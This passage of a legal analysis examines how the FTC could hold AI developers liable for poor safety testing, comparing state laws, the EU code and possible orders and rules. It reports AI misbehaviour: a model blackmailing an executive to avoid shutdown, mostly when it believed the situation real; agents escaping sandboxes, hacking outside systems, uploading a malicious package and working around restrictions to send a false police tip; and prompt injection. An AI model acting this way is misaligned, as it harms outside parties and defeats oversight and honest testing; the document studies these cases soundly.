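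The European Union asks for more before release. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains that a company that signs the code must assess a model's risks before releasing it in the EU and before any significant update. It must also send the EU's AI Office a report on the model before putting it on the market, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). Signing is voluntary, but the code helps companies meet duties that are binding under EU law, as the chapter's chairs explain on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The code is not binding in the United States, but a developer that follows it in Europe would have difficulty arguing to a US judge that assessing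 risks before release is impractical.

President Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), called for a voluntary framework under which developers can give the US government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models are covered. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing, though Ropes & Gray (2026) emphasizes that it creates an extensive and lasting system for review.

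A classified test cannot guide the whole industry, but the order lets the government share its assessments with developers. If a developer learned from an assessment that its model was unusually good at breaking into computers and released it without further safeguards, it would have had much clearer notice than any public guide could give.

| Document | Status | Legal force in the US |
|---|---|---|
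| NIST framework and generative AI profile | Published in 2023 and 2024 | Voluntary |
| CAISI's benchmark practices | Draft, with comments due by March 31, 2026 | Voluntary |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
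| EU code, safety chapter | Published July 10, 2025 | None |
| June 2026 executive order | Signed June 2, 2026 | Voluntary for developers |

### False statements under the state laws

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both prohibit a developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it is following its own framework. Neither provision mentions consumers' choices, so a state could avoid the FTC's difficulty in showing that a safety framework affected those choices.

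In another way the state laws are more lenient, because they excuse a statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances. Under Section 5, good faith does not excuse a statement that misleads consumers. Suppose a developer reports that outside experts tested its model for two weeks, but a hidden account error had locked them out after three days. Under the state laws, the developer would have a good defense if it had relied on normal records. It would have a poor one if the experts had complained and nobody had read their emails, because an honest belief also has to be reasonable.

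Large developers can also be penalized for failing to follow their frameworks, even if they made no false statement. But they can change a framework, including by dropping a test they find inconvenient, as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. California's legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith exception while the bill was under discussion, according to the California State Assembly. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum for one violation is 0.2% of that revenue. Developers with less revenue are also forbidden to lie about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clauses in both laws apply only to large developers.

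Both laws add to a developer's other legal duties, so a company could comply fully with SB 53 and still face an unfairness claim. A judge might give that compliance some weight. But the California legislature wrote that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care", beyond the transparency that the law requires.

### Does common practice show what is reasonable?

Developers describe many of their tests in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. By 2025 the main cards had much in common. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's for GPT-5 both reported tests of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into computers or do complex work on its own. Both companies also tested their safeguards by attacking them, and both gave early access to outside testers, including government institutes in the United States and Britain. Davis Wright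 Tremaine (2026) reports that major developers have voluntary agreements with CAISI, which tests their models before release for risks such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons.

Developers commonly test for dangerous abilities, test their safeguards, involve some outside testers, compare the results with their own thresholds and publish a summary. But their thresholds differ, and one company's outside testers may have more time or access than another's. When California's legislators passed SB 53, they called safety frameworks an industry best practice but found that not every developer reported enough to protect the public.

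Common practice is useful evidence because it shows that a measure is feasible and that a company could have known about it, but it does not prove that the measure is enough. In the best-known American case on this point, two tugboats without working radios missed weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey in 1928. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but in 1932 Judge Learned Hand held the owner responsible, reasoning that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a cheap and useful device. AI developers could likewise be held responsible for leaving out an inexpensive check, even if all of them left it out.

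A common practice can also be a mere habit, as forced password changes turned out to be. Reporting some benchmark scores may become another, because a high score may show only that the model saw the questions during training and remembers the answers. NIST has started a program that tests models on data they cannot have seen, beginning with models that interpret images, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. A developer that kept reporting scores from leaked questions because its competitors did would be following custom but learning little about its model.

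The FTC should therefore consider what a practice achieves as well as how many companies follow it. A test that has found real faults at several companies deserves more weight than one that appears in every system card but has never changed a release decision.

### How does this compare with data security?

The FTC built its data-security standard on flaws that experts already knew about. Some flaws in generative models are just as well known. Researchers have warned since 2022 about "prompt injection", in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email and an AI agent that reads the text follows them. The attack resembles the database attack in the Guess case, and the FTC could again point to years of public warnings.

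It would be harder to show that a reliable fix was available for a language model. Programmers can stop the database attack by keeping commands separate from the information that visitors enter. A language model receives instructions and information as one stream of text, so it has no equally reliable way to keep them apart. Developers can train a model to resist hidden instructions and filter out some of them, but a determined attacker may still find wording that works.

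A developer can still limit the damage, for example by requiring a person's confirmation before an agent deletes a database or sends money. For flaws like this, the FTC would do better to fault a company for giving an agent unnecessary power than for failing to make it immune to attack.

Tests of generative models are also harder to repeat. Trying the password "micros" on a hotel computer gives the same result every time, but a chatbot may answer the same question safely one time and dangerously the next. Small changes in wording can also affect the answer. An agent's result also depends on the tools and time the tester gives it. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) says that its researchers' work on the reliability of agents is directly relevant to NIST's draft on benchmarks.

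These differences weaken the comparison most for the model's own behavior. The data-security cases apply almost unchanged to the computers, accounts and networks around the model, because those are ordinary technology.

### How reliable are the tests?

Chance alone can make a test result misleading. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous answers to 25 of 500 test questions, or 5%. If the developer tried another 500 questions of the same kind, the rate could easily be anywhere from about 3% to 7%. A competitor that scored 4% on the first set might be no safer. To find better ways to state this uncertainty, CAISI researchers evaluated 22 models on three popular benchmarks (NIST), using a statistical model that also estimates each question's difficulty. NIST's *New Report* presents the method as a way to make benchmark results more valid, but the method cannot help if none of the questions test for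 the danger.

Models may also recognize that they are being tested. In 2025, Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked which came from tests and which from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and a group of humans scored 0.92. The study shows that models can often tell the difference, but it does not show that they behave differently as a result.

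In a June 2025 Anthropic experiment, Claude Opus 4 managed email for a fictional company and discovered that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The researchers told the model to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was being tested. The scenario was artificial, and a model's stated belief may not be what caused its choice, but the gap is too large for a developer to ignore.

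Such a gap could make a safety test understate how often a model misbehaves. Suppose a model misbehaves at those same two rates and recognizes 80% of tests as tests. It would misbehave in about 16% of tests. If it mistook only 10% of similar real situations for tests, it would misbehave in about 50% of those situations, so the developer would have measured less than a third of the true rate.

The error can also go the other way. A model that mistakes a real computer for a practice target has less reason to hold back from attacking it. Anthropic mistakenly told its model in a prompt that it was in a simulation, so the prompt was a possible source of danger.

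Both studies used models from 2025, so their exact figures may not apply to current ones. They matter legally because a developer can no longer treat a clean test result as proof of safe behavior. The developer could make its tests more realistic and monitor the model after release. The FTC, in turn, cannot claim that one more test would have revealed how a model behaves if the model might also have recognized that test as a test.

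### Which practices are firm enough to be a minimum?

A minimum standard should consist of measures that are known to work, cheap compared with the harm they prevent, and easy for an outsider to check. Five practices meet that description reasonably well:

| Practice | Why a developer could be expected to follow it |
|---|---|
| Check that test environments are isolated, and monitor agents inside them | Agents have already broken out, and a network check has a clear answer |
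| Test the uses the company advertises and the obvious dangers of those uses | The FTC already faulted Rite Aid and Workado for similar gaps |
| Try publicly known ways of defeating the safeguards | Attackers can find the same methods, and testers can repeat them |
| Repeat safety tests after a major change | An update can break something that worked before, as it did at Nomad |
| Record test results and warnings, and review them before release | It costs little and shows what the company knew |

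Isolation is the firmest of these. Before testing an agent's hacking ability, an engineer can try to reach the internet from inside the test environment. If the connection works, the environment is not isolated. The developer can also set alarms for unexpected traffic and keep a way to shut the test down, which matters because the breach at Hugging Face went on for days. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announced a suit accusing OpenAI of developing and testing models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

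Repeating tests also has wide support. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a new report when a developer releases a substantially modified model, and the EU code requires a new risk assessment before a significant update. Deciding which changes are major is difficult, and SB 53 lets each developer explain how it decides. A sensible minimum list of major changes would include retraining the model, weakening a safeguard, and giving an agent a new power such as running code or making payments, but not cosmetic changes to the interface.

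The amount of testing should depend on the product and the company, as it does in data security. A small firm that builds a medical chatbot on another company's model cannot repeat that company's tests for biological weapons, but it can ask a pharmacist to write several hundred questions about mixing medicines and check the answers. Section 5 covers such a firm, but the state laws do not, because it has not trained a frontier model.

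Several other practices are too disputed for the FTC to treat as a legal minimum. Thresholds for dangerous capabilities are the clearest example. Experts who agree that a model should not help a novice make a biological weapon may still disagree about which test score shows that it can. A model might answer difficult laboratory questions correctly and still be little help to someone with no practical skill. The state laws let each developer set its own threshold, and the government's threshold for hacking is classified. The FTC could still act against a company that ignored its own threshold, because the agency would not have to choose the threshold itself.

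Whether companies must use outside testers is also unsettled. Outsiders have less reason to overlook a fault, and the largest developers already use them. But Illinois, the first state to require an independent audit, won't do so until 2028, and smaller companies may have trouble finding qualified testers. The Carnegie report says that California itself still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. For now, the FTC could more easily fault a company for ignoring outside testers' findings than for not hiring any.

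Tests for hidden intentions, such as whether a model would deceive its developer, are valuable research but a weak basis for liability. A model may pass such a test because it recognizes that it is being tested, and experts do not agree on what a pass would prove. There is also no agreed rate of dangerous answers at which a chatbot becomes too risky to release, so the FTC would have to argue in each case under § 45(n) that the rate was too high.

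The date of a release matters too, because the FTC would have to judge each company by what it could have known at the time. A developer that tested an agent carelessly in early 2026 could argue that nobody had yet seen an agent break out and attack a real company, but it could not make that argument about tests run that December.

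## What could the FTC order a developer to do, and what would a breach cost?

The FTC can order a company to change its conduct, but it usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. A developer that released a poorly tested model would mainly risk years of supervision, with large penalties if it disobeyed the FTC's order. The order's wording matters because it determines what counts as disobedience.

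### Orders, audits and penalties

The basic remedy is a cease-and-desist order. According to the FTC, the order generally becomes binding 60 days after the company receives it, unless the commissioners or a court suspend it. Most companies instead sign a consent order, which carries the same penalties if broken.

FTC orders often cover more than the original violation, so that a company cannot resume it in a slightly different form. Lawyers call this "fencing-in". Inside Privacy's *Eleventh Circuit LabMD Decision Potentially Limits FTC's Remedial Powers* notes that the judges in the LabMD case did not discuss this long-standing doctrine. If an agent escaped its test environment during a hacking test, the FTC could still cite the doctrine to justify an order covering all of the developer's agent tests.

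The order against LabMD, which Tjoflat's opinion in *Labmd, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* reprints, shows how closely the FTC supervises a company. LabMD would have had to arrange the usual 20 years of outside assessments, keep for five years any document that cast doubt on its compliance, give all its managers a copy of the order, and tell the FTC 30 days before a merger or a bankruptcy filing. The assessor would have needed one of three security certificates or the FTC's approval. No equally established certificate exists for people who test generative models, so in an AI case the FTC would probably have to approve each assessor itself.

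The maximum penalty for breaking an order is $53,088 per violation, according to eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025). Agencies normally raise their maximum penalties every year for inflation, but this figure dates from January 2025. The Federal Maritime Commission's *Inflation Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties* (2026) cites White House budget guidance for leaving that agency's maximums unchanged in 2026, and the same guidance probably explains why the FTC's did not rise. Each day that a company keeps disobeying an order counts as a separate violation, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §45*. A federal court sets the penalty and can also order the company to take particular steps.

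The total penalty depends on how the court counts violations. Suppose an order forbids a developer to connect a model under test to the internet without approval, and the developer connects one without approval in 40 tests over 12 days. The maximum is about $2.1 million if the court counts each test as a violation, but about $637,000 if it counts each day as one. A developer that goes a full year without hiring an assessor the order requires could owe up to $19.4 million.

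Courts rarely impose penalties near the maximum when the number of violations is very high. In 1981 the Third Circuit treated nearly 18 million mailings by Reader's Digest as separate violations of a consent order, but it upheld a penalty of $1.75 million, or about ten cents each. The largest penalties have come from settlements. Google paid $22.5 million in 2012 and Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019, both over alleged breaches of privacy orders. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would take in $22.5 million in about ten hours and $5 billion in three months, so a penalty like Google's would hardly deter it.

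### Can the FTC get customers their money back?

The FTC used to have a faster way to obtain money. Section 13(b) of the FTC Act lets it ask a federal court for a permanent injunction without first holding its own hearing, and appeals courts had read this to allow refunds too. This was the agency's main way of getting money for first violations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021).

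The Supreme Court ended the practice in *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021), a case about deceptive payday loans. A lower court had ordered Scott Tucker, who controlled the lending companies, to pay $1.27 billion. The justices unanimously reversed that decision, reasoning that an injunction concerns future conduct, while a refund concerns the past. They also doubted that Congress would have set conditions for refunds in Section 19 of the Act if the FTC could avoid them by using Section 13(b).

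The FTC can still use Section 19, but the process is slow. The FTC has to win its own hearing, wait until the order is final, and then sue. The law's text on FindLaw requires it to show that a reasonable person would have known the practice was "dishonest or fraudulent". It must also begin the hearing within three years of the practice and sue within a year of the order becoming final. The court can then order refunds, damages or the cancellation of contracts, but not punitive damages. The LabMD case took nearly five years from complaint to appeal ruling, and a developer could replace its model several times in that time.

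The dishonesty condition would exclude many cases about poor testing. The FTC could easily meet it if a developer invented test results, but running too few tests is careless rather than dishonest, unless the developer's managers knew of a danger and hid it. If the FTC met the condition, Section 19 would let the court compensate companies as well as consumers, so a business hacked by an AI agent might recover the cost of repairs.

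Companies can still agree to pay in a settlement with the FTC, as Cox Media Group did in August 2026. But a developer can offer less because it knows how long the agency would need to win money through Section 19.

### Does a developer have a right to a jury?

In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose civil penalties for securities fraud in its own hearings. The Constitution guarantees a jury in most lawsuits of the kind that English common-law courts used to hear, and the Court considered penalties meant to punish typical of such lawsuits. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) summarizes this decision and a later one that limits its effect.

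*Jarkesy* has little direct effect on the FTC, which already has to ask a federal court for penalties. The FTC's own hearings end in an order about the company's conduct, a type of remedy that courts have traditionally granted without a jury.

Meta has argued more broadly that an FTC hearing violates its right to a jury because the law allows for penalties later, according to JD Supra's *Challenging the FTC's Constitutionality*. The argument has some force, because if the FTC later sued a developer for breaking an order, the trial would be about whether the developer had obeyed the order, not whether its original testing had been unfair.

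In *FCC v. AT&T*, decided June 4, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) may issue penalty orders without a jury, because a company can refuse to pay and wait for a full jury trial. The FTC can cite the decision to show that an agency may hold a hearing before any jury is involved. A developer can answer that the FCC's findings have no effect at the later trial, whereas an FTC order is binding without a jury trial.

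The developer's argument for a jury trial would be strongest if the FTC sought damages under Section 19. Juries have traditionally decided damages, and Section 19 generally makes the FTC's earlier findings of fact conclusive. Refunds would be safer for the agency because they restore what customers lost and do not punish the company.

### Could the FTC make a developer delete its model?

The FTC has already ordered a company, Everalbum, to delete AI models. Everalbum ran Ever, an app for storing and organizing photos, and in 2017 added a feature that used facial recognition to group them. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had promised to use facial recognition only for users who turned it on, but had turned it on automatically for most users and given them no way to turn it off. The FTC also alleged that Everalbum kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts.

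According to the FTC, Everalbum's 2021 settlement required the company to delete those photos, along with the models and algorithms it had developed using its users' pictures. The Washington Legal Foundation (2021) wrote that this appeared to be the first FTC settlement to require deleting technology as well as data. According to World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent setting face recognition settlement*, Commissioner Rohit Chopra said the company had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception" and noted that the FTC had previously let companies keep algorithms built with improperly obtained data.

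The FTC used the same remedy against Rite Aid in 2023. Both companies had narrow systems that they could give up without closing their main business, and Rite Aid could do so without closing any stores.

Deletion is a much worse fit for a large general-purpose model. The Everalbum order covered any model developed "in whole or in part" with the users' biometric information. Suppose a developer spent $300 million training a model on 10 trillion words, and 50 million of those words came from private chats it had promised not to use. The chats would be 0.0005% of the data, but an order with the same wording would require the developer to delete the whole model. It could also cover smaller models that the developer had trained on the large model's answers.

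Chopra's reasoning also does not fit a case about poor testing. Everalbum gained its models by misusing photos, so deleting the models removed the gain. A developer that skips safety tests may have obtained all its data lawfully. Its gain is an earlier release, and the FTC could remove that advantage by making the developer withdraw the model until it has done the tests. Deletion might also do harm, since researchers could no longer study why the model failed. If the developer had let the public download the model, deleting its own copy would achieve little.

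Deletion would make sense in some cases. For example, if a developer retrained a safe model on customers' medical records without permission, the FTC could order it to delete the retrained version and return to the earlier one. This would harm the developer and its other customers much less than losing the model entirely.

### Two ways to write a testing order

Suppose the FTC has found that a developer tested hacking agents carelessly and released models after too few checks. It could write a general order like this one:

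> The company shall maintain a comprehensive safety program, reasonably designed to find and reduce the risks of its AI models before release. The program shall include tests and safeguards suited to the company's size and each model's abilities.

Or it could write a specific order that names what the company must and must not do:

> 1. The company shall not give a model under test access to the live internet unless a named officer has first approved it in writing. The approval shall state the purpose, the permitted addresses and the end date.
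> 2. Before each test of a model's ability to hack, an engineer shall try to reach an outside address from inside the test environment and record the result. If the attempt succeeds and no approval covers it, the company shall not begin the test.
> 3. The company shall not release a model to the public until it has run every test in Schedule A on the version it will release, and a named officer has signed a record of the results.
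> 4. The company shall keep these records for five years.

The general order has the weakness that defeated the FTC in the LabMD case. It does not specify any test, so a judge could not tell from it whether the developer had to check for, say, instructions hidden in web pages.

The specific order avoids this problem because no expert has to say what is reasonable. The FTC could show a judge a network log in which the model reached an outside website, then ask the developer to show that the connection was approved. The order resembles the narrow one about unauthorized programs that Tjoflat thought would have been "easily enforceable" against LabMD. For the complaint to match the order, the FTC would need to accuse the developer of particular acts, such as running a hacking test on an internet-connected machine, and not just of poor safety in general.

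The FTC would have to account for this problem even if the developer were based outside the Eleventh Circuit, because a company can appeal an FTC order in any circuit where it does business, and nearly every large developer has customers in Florida, which is in the Eleventh. Dechert's *Appellate Court Directs FTC to Be More Specific in its Data-Security Orders* adds that the judges' criticism of "reasonable" might influence other courts when they decide whether a company broke the law, because the FTC applies the same standard to that question.

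The specific order also has gaps. An officer could approve every request without reading it. The order needs careful definitions too, since a test machine might be cut off from the internet but still able to download software from a company server that is online. An agent could also do damage through the company's own network without reaching the internet. Schedule A would go out of date, as the FTC's old advice on changing passwords did. Within a few years, new models might recognize every test on the list.

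The FTC could reduce the last problem by adding a fifth paragraph that requires an outside assessor to list, each year, any tests or safeguards the developer lacks. The developer would have 30 days to adopt each one or explain in writing why it had not. A judge could easily check whether the developer had answered, without deciding who was right. The developer could reject every suggestion, but its written reasons would be useful evidence if a test it rejected would have prevented an accident.

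In a settlement, the FTC could combine the general and specific orders, as it has done in data security since 2019. The general part would cover new dangers as long as the developer cooperated, and the specific part would still be enforceable if the developer did not.

### Would a formal rule work better?

An order applies to one company. Section 18 of the FTC Act lets the agency write a rule for all of them. The procedure, in the text on govinfo, has four main steps:

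1. The FTC publishes an advance notice that describes the problem and possible solutions, invites comments, and sends the notice to two committees of Congress.
2. It publishes the proposed text with its reasons, after giving the committees 30 days' warning.
3. It takes written comments and offers an informal hearing, where participants may be able to cross-examine witnesses about important disputed facts.
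4. It publishes the final rule with a statement about how common the practice is, why it is unfair or deceptive, and what the rule will do to the economy, including small businesses.

Opponents then have 60 days to challenge the rule in a federal appeals court. The court must strike it down if the record lacks substantial evidence for it, or if the FTC's limits on cross-examination prevented a fair decision on the facts.

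The law does not set a total time for making a rule. A recent rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies took a little over two years, from an advance notice in December 2021 to a final rule in early 2024. Hardly anyone defends that kind of fraud, so a rule on AI testing would probably take longer, and a court challenge could add a year or more. Some legal scholars blame the FTC's long break from rulemaking more on business lobbying and a political turn against regulation than on the procedure. The agency is still willing to use its rules. In September 2026 it asked for comments on updating the impersonation rule, according to Newsroom America.

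Before the FTC proposes a rule against a practice, it must show that the practice is "prevalent", using either cease-and-desist orders it has already issued about the practice or other evidence of a widespread pattern. Congress expressly excluded consent orders, which settle a case, when it let the FTC penalize other companies for copying a condemned practice, but the passage on prevalence does not exclude them. The FTC could therefore argue that several settlements with AI developers would be enough. It could also point to the break-ins that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have disclosed, because those three are a sizable share of the few companies that build the most advanced models. It would have less evidence that developers commonly skip tests before release, because outsiders seldom know which tests a developer ran.

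A rule's main advantage is that it allows penalties for a first violation. A company that breaks a rule can owe up to $53,088 per violation if it knew, or should have known from the circumstances, that the rule prohibited its conduct. Customers could also get refunds under Section 19 without proof of dishonesty, even if the company did not know about the rule.

The FTC could get part of this advantage by winning a fully contested case, because it could then penalize other developers that knowingly copied the practice. It usually proves this "actual knowledge" by showing that it had already sent the developer a copy of the decision.

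| Route | Which companies it covers | Penalty for a company's first violation of Section 5? |
|---|---|---|
| Consent order | The company that signs | No, only for breaking the order |
| Order after a contested case | The company that loses, and others that knowingly copy the practice | Not for the company that loses, but possible for the others |
| Section 18 rule | Every company that the rule describes | Yes, if the company knew or should have known |

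The main drawback of the contested case is that the developer can prevent it by offering to settle. The commissioners could refuse, but they would be trading a guaranteed order for the chance of a ruling that applied more widely, and they might lose the case.

A rule would share some of the specific order's weaknesses. Section 18 requires a rule to define unfair practices "with specificity", so "test your models reasonably" would probably not be specific enough. The FTC could require all developers to check that their test environments are isolated, but a list of required tests would become outdated, and the FTC would have to repeat the rulemaking procedure to make any substantive change to it. Section 18 also bars rules that regulate standards and certification activities, which could complicate attempts to control how private bodies certify models.

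### Could the FTC stop a release beforehand?

Section 13(b) lets the FTC go to court when it has reason to believe that a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. A judge can then issue a preliminary injunction, which would keep a model off the market while the FTC pursued its case. The judge has to consider how likely the FTC is to win its case and weigh the harm an injunction would cause against the harm of waiting.

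In 2019 the Third Circuit interpreted "about to violate" narrowly. The FTC had accused the drug company Shire ViroPharma of filing baseless petitions with the Food and Drug Administration to delay a cheaper version of its drug, but the company had stopped five years before the FTC sued. The judges held that the FTC needed to describe "existing or impending conduct", and that a past violation and a likelihood of another were not enough, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Will the FTC Need to Rethink its Enforcement Playbook?* (2018, updated after the ruling).

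The judges also wrote that Section 13(b) does not cover hypothetical conduct or "the mere suspicion that such conduct may yet occur", as Troutman's *Third Circuit Affirms Limit on FTC's Authority to Sue in Federal Court* reports. The ruling may still allow a case about an upcoming release, because FDA Law Blog's *Third Circuit Hands the FTC a Stunning Loss* (2019) quotes the judges as saying that the FTC can use Section 13(b) to deal quickly with "ongoing or impending illegal conduct". The release of a model with a set launch date is impending, whether or not a judge considers the model safe.

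The FTC would have more trouble proving that the release itself would be illegal. It would need evidence that:

- the developer had firm plans to release the model soon;
- it had not run a particular test, or had run it and ignored the result;
- the model was likely to injure people who could not reasonably protect themselves;
- the harm that a delay would prevent was greater than the harm it would cause.

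To get a preliminary injunction, the FTC would only have to show that it was likely to prove the violation later, but it could rarely gather enough evidence before the model's release. The risk summaries that California and New York require come out only with the model. The FTC could demand internal documents earlier, but the developer could delay handing them over by challenging the demand. The most realistic case would begin with an employee who brought the FTC a failed test result and an email ordering the launch to go ahead.

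The developer would probably argue that a model's answers are speech and that the government was trying to censor them before publication, which courts are especially suspicious of. The FTC could strengthen its position by asking for less, such as limiting the release to a few thousand users until the developer finished one specified test. The FTC's case for a complete halt would be strongest if the developer planned to let the public download the model, because no later order could recall the copies.

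The FTC would have a better chance of stopping a dangerous test than of stopping a release. If a developer runs hacking tests every week on machines connected to the internet, the FTC can argue that the developer "is violating" the law, without having to predict its future conduct. It can then ask a judge to stop the tests until the developer disconnects the machines.

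## Is the FTC now using this power against AI developers?

The FTC is investigating AI developers under Section 5 and has demanded documents about their safety incidents and safeguards. An investigation is not an accusation. These are its main steps up to late October 2026:

| Date | What the FTC did | Who it concerned |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Demand for documents and answers becomes public | OpenAI |
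| September 11, 2025 | Orders to answer questions about companion chatbots | Seven companies |
| July 1, 2026 | Proposed policy statement on accuracy in AI systems | All developers |
| September 30, 2026 | Confirmation of an investigation begun that summer | OpenAI, Anthropic and others |
| October 14, 2026 | Demands for documents | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| October 26, 2026 | Demands for testimony | Anthropic executives, and people at companies the FTC did not name |

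As early as 2023, when Lina Khan was its chair, the FTC asked OpenAI how the company assessed the risks of a new language model before releasing it. The question was part of a 20-page demand that The Washington Post published. The agency also asked about false statements the models made about real people, and about a bug that had shown some ChatGPT users parts of other subscribers' payment details.

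The 2025 orders were part of a study, which the FTC can carry out without suspecting anyone of an offense. Under Ferguson, the agency asked Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI how they tested and monitored companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers, before and after release. The answers could help the FTC learn what is normal in the industry. A company that had tested much less than its competitors would then have trouble defending its practice as ordinary.

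The 2026 demands are longer and could lead to a case. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each runs to more than 50 pages and asks for marketing materials and privacy policies as well as records of incidents and safeguards. This suggests that the FTC is considering both deception and unfairness, since it could compare what the companies told customers with what their engineers did.

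The agency has disclosed little else. It confirmed the demands but declined further comment, according to CBS News. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) notes that neither CBS nor ABC described any specific conduct under review when the agency confirmed the investigation two weeks earlier. According to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026), Anthropic expects the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

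### What happened in the tests

The FTC's investigation started before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the break-ins of 2026, which news reports usually give as its cause. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reports that it predates OpenAI's July 21 announcement about Hugging Face. Anthropic's first disclosure came nine days after that announcement. The FTC must therefore have had some other reason to begin, which it has not stated. The break-ins then gave it specific events to ask about.

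OpenAI reported that models it was testing had escaped their sandbox, an isolated test environment, and compromised parts of the systems that run Hugging Face's service. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

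CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) describes Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents as having escaped their testing environments. That fits OpenAI's account better than Anthropic's, since Anthropic had left a connection open. The difference would matter in an unfairness case. A simple connection check before the test would have found Anthropic's error, but to fault OpenAI, the FTC would have to show that OpenAI's sandbox was too weak for the models inside it or that the company noticed the escape too slowly. Experts might disagree about both.

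On October 9 Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) disclosed a broader problem. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, and in most cases had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026) reported that in one case Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

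In those accounts, the companies admit what happened, but not that it was illegal. Other claims are still allegations. Walker reports that a public interest law group that sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in accused it of "knowingly employing an unfair business practice". OpenAI has not admitted knowing that its sandbox was unsafe. Walker also cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of potential security incidents. Nobody had established how many of them involved any harm.

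The admitted facts are better evidence of carelessness than of consumer injury. A spam tip wastes police time but does consumers little harm, and Hugging Face is a company, so the FTC would still need to find injured consumers or buyers misled by a safety claim. That may be another reason it asked for advertisements and privacy policies.

OpenAI could reply that it has been cautious. On September 28 it halted the release of its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model did badly in safety tests. This shows that a test result can stop a launch, but the FTC could then ask what scores OpenAI had accepted for the models it did release.

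### Why is METR involved?

METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, including how long a task an agent can complete without help. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) lists it alongside the two developers as a subject of the investigation. According to Bot Mutiny, CBS reported only that the FTC planned to request information from METR. The agency has not publicly explained its interest in METR.

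The most likely explanation is that METR has useful records. It has tested models for the leading developers, so it may know what a company learned before a release, how much access the company gave its testers and whether the published summary matched the results. Curi reports that the FTC intended to send later demands to "third party AI organizations", which fits METR. The FTC can demand documents from anyone who may hold relevant evidence, so METR's nonprofit status would not protect it from a request. METR could still argue that Section 5 does not cover its own conduct.

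A request could harm METR even if it has done nothing wrong. Answering a demand like the ones sent to the developers would take a small organization weeks of work. Testers who expect the government to read their notes might also write fewer notes or soften their criticism, and developers might give them less access. The FTC could reduce these risks by asking METR only for its final reports and its correspondence about particular releases.

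### Is undisclosed steering deceptive?

The FTC's proposed policy statement applies Section 5 to AI developers in a very different way. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the FTC to explain how Section 5 applies when a developer changes a model's outputs to comply with state law (Inside Privacy, 2026). The commissioners approved a nine-page proposal 2–0 and took comments until July 31 (PPC Land, 2026).

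The FTC argues, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2026) summarizes it, that developers have marketed their products as tools that give the best answer possible within technical and resource limits, so users expect accuracy. The FTC considers it deceptive for a developer to secretly steer the model toward some other goal, because users then don't get what the marketing led them to expect.

Suppose a landlord pays for a model that predicts which applicants will keep up with the rent, and the developer quietly adjusts the predictions to comply with a state law that penalizes unequal results between groups. Under the FTC's theory, the developer has still deceived the landlord. The agency had Colorado's AI law in mind. According to the FTC's release, federal law would override, or preempt, a state law of this kind wherever the two conflict. That is an ambitious claim for a policy statement, which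 the law firm BCLP (2026) describes as normally the least binding form of agency guidance. Any preemption would have to come from Section 5 itself, and a court would decide whether the two laws conflict.

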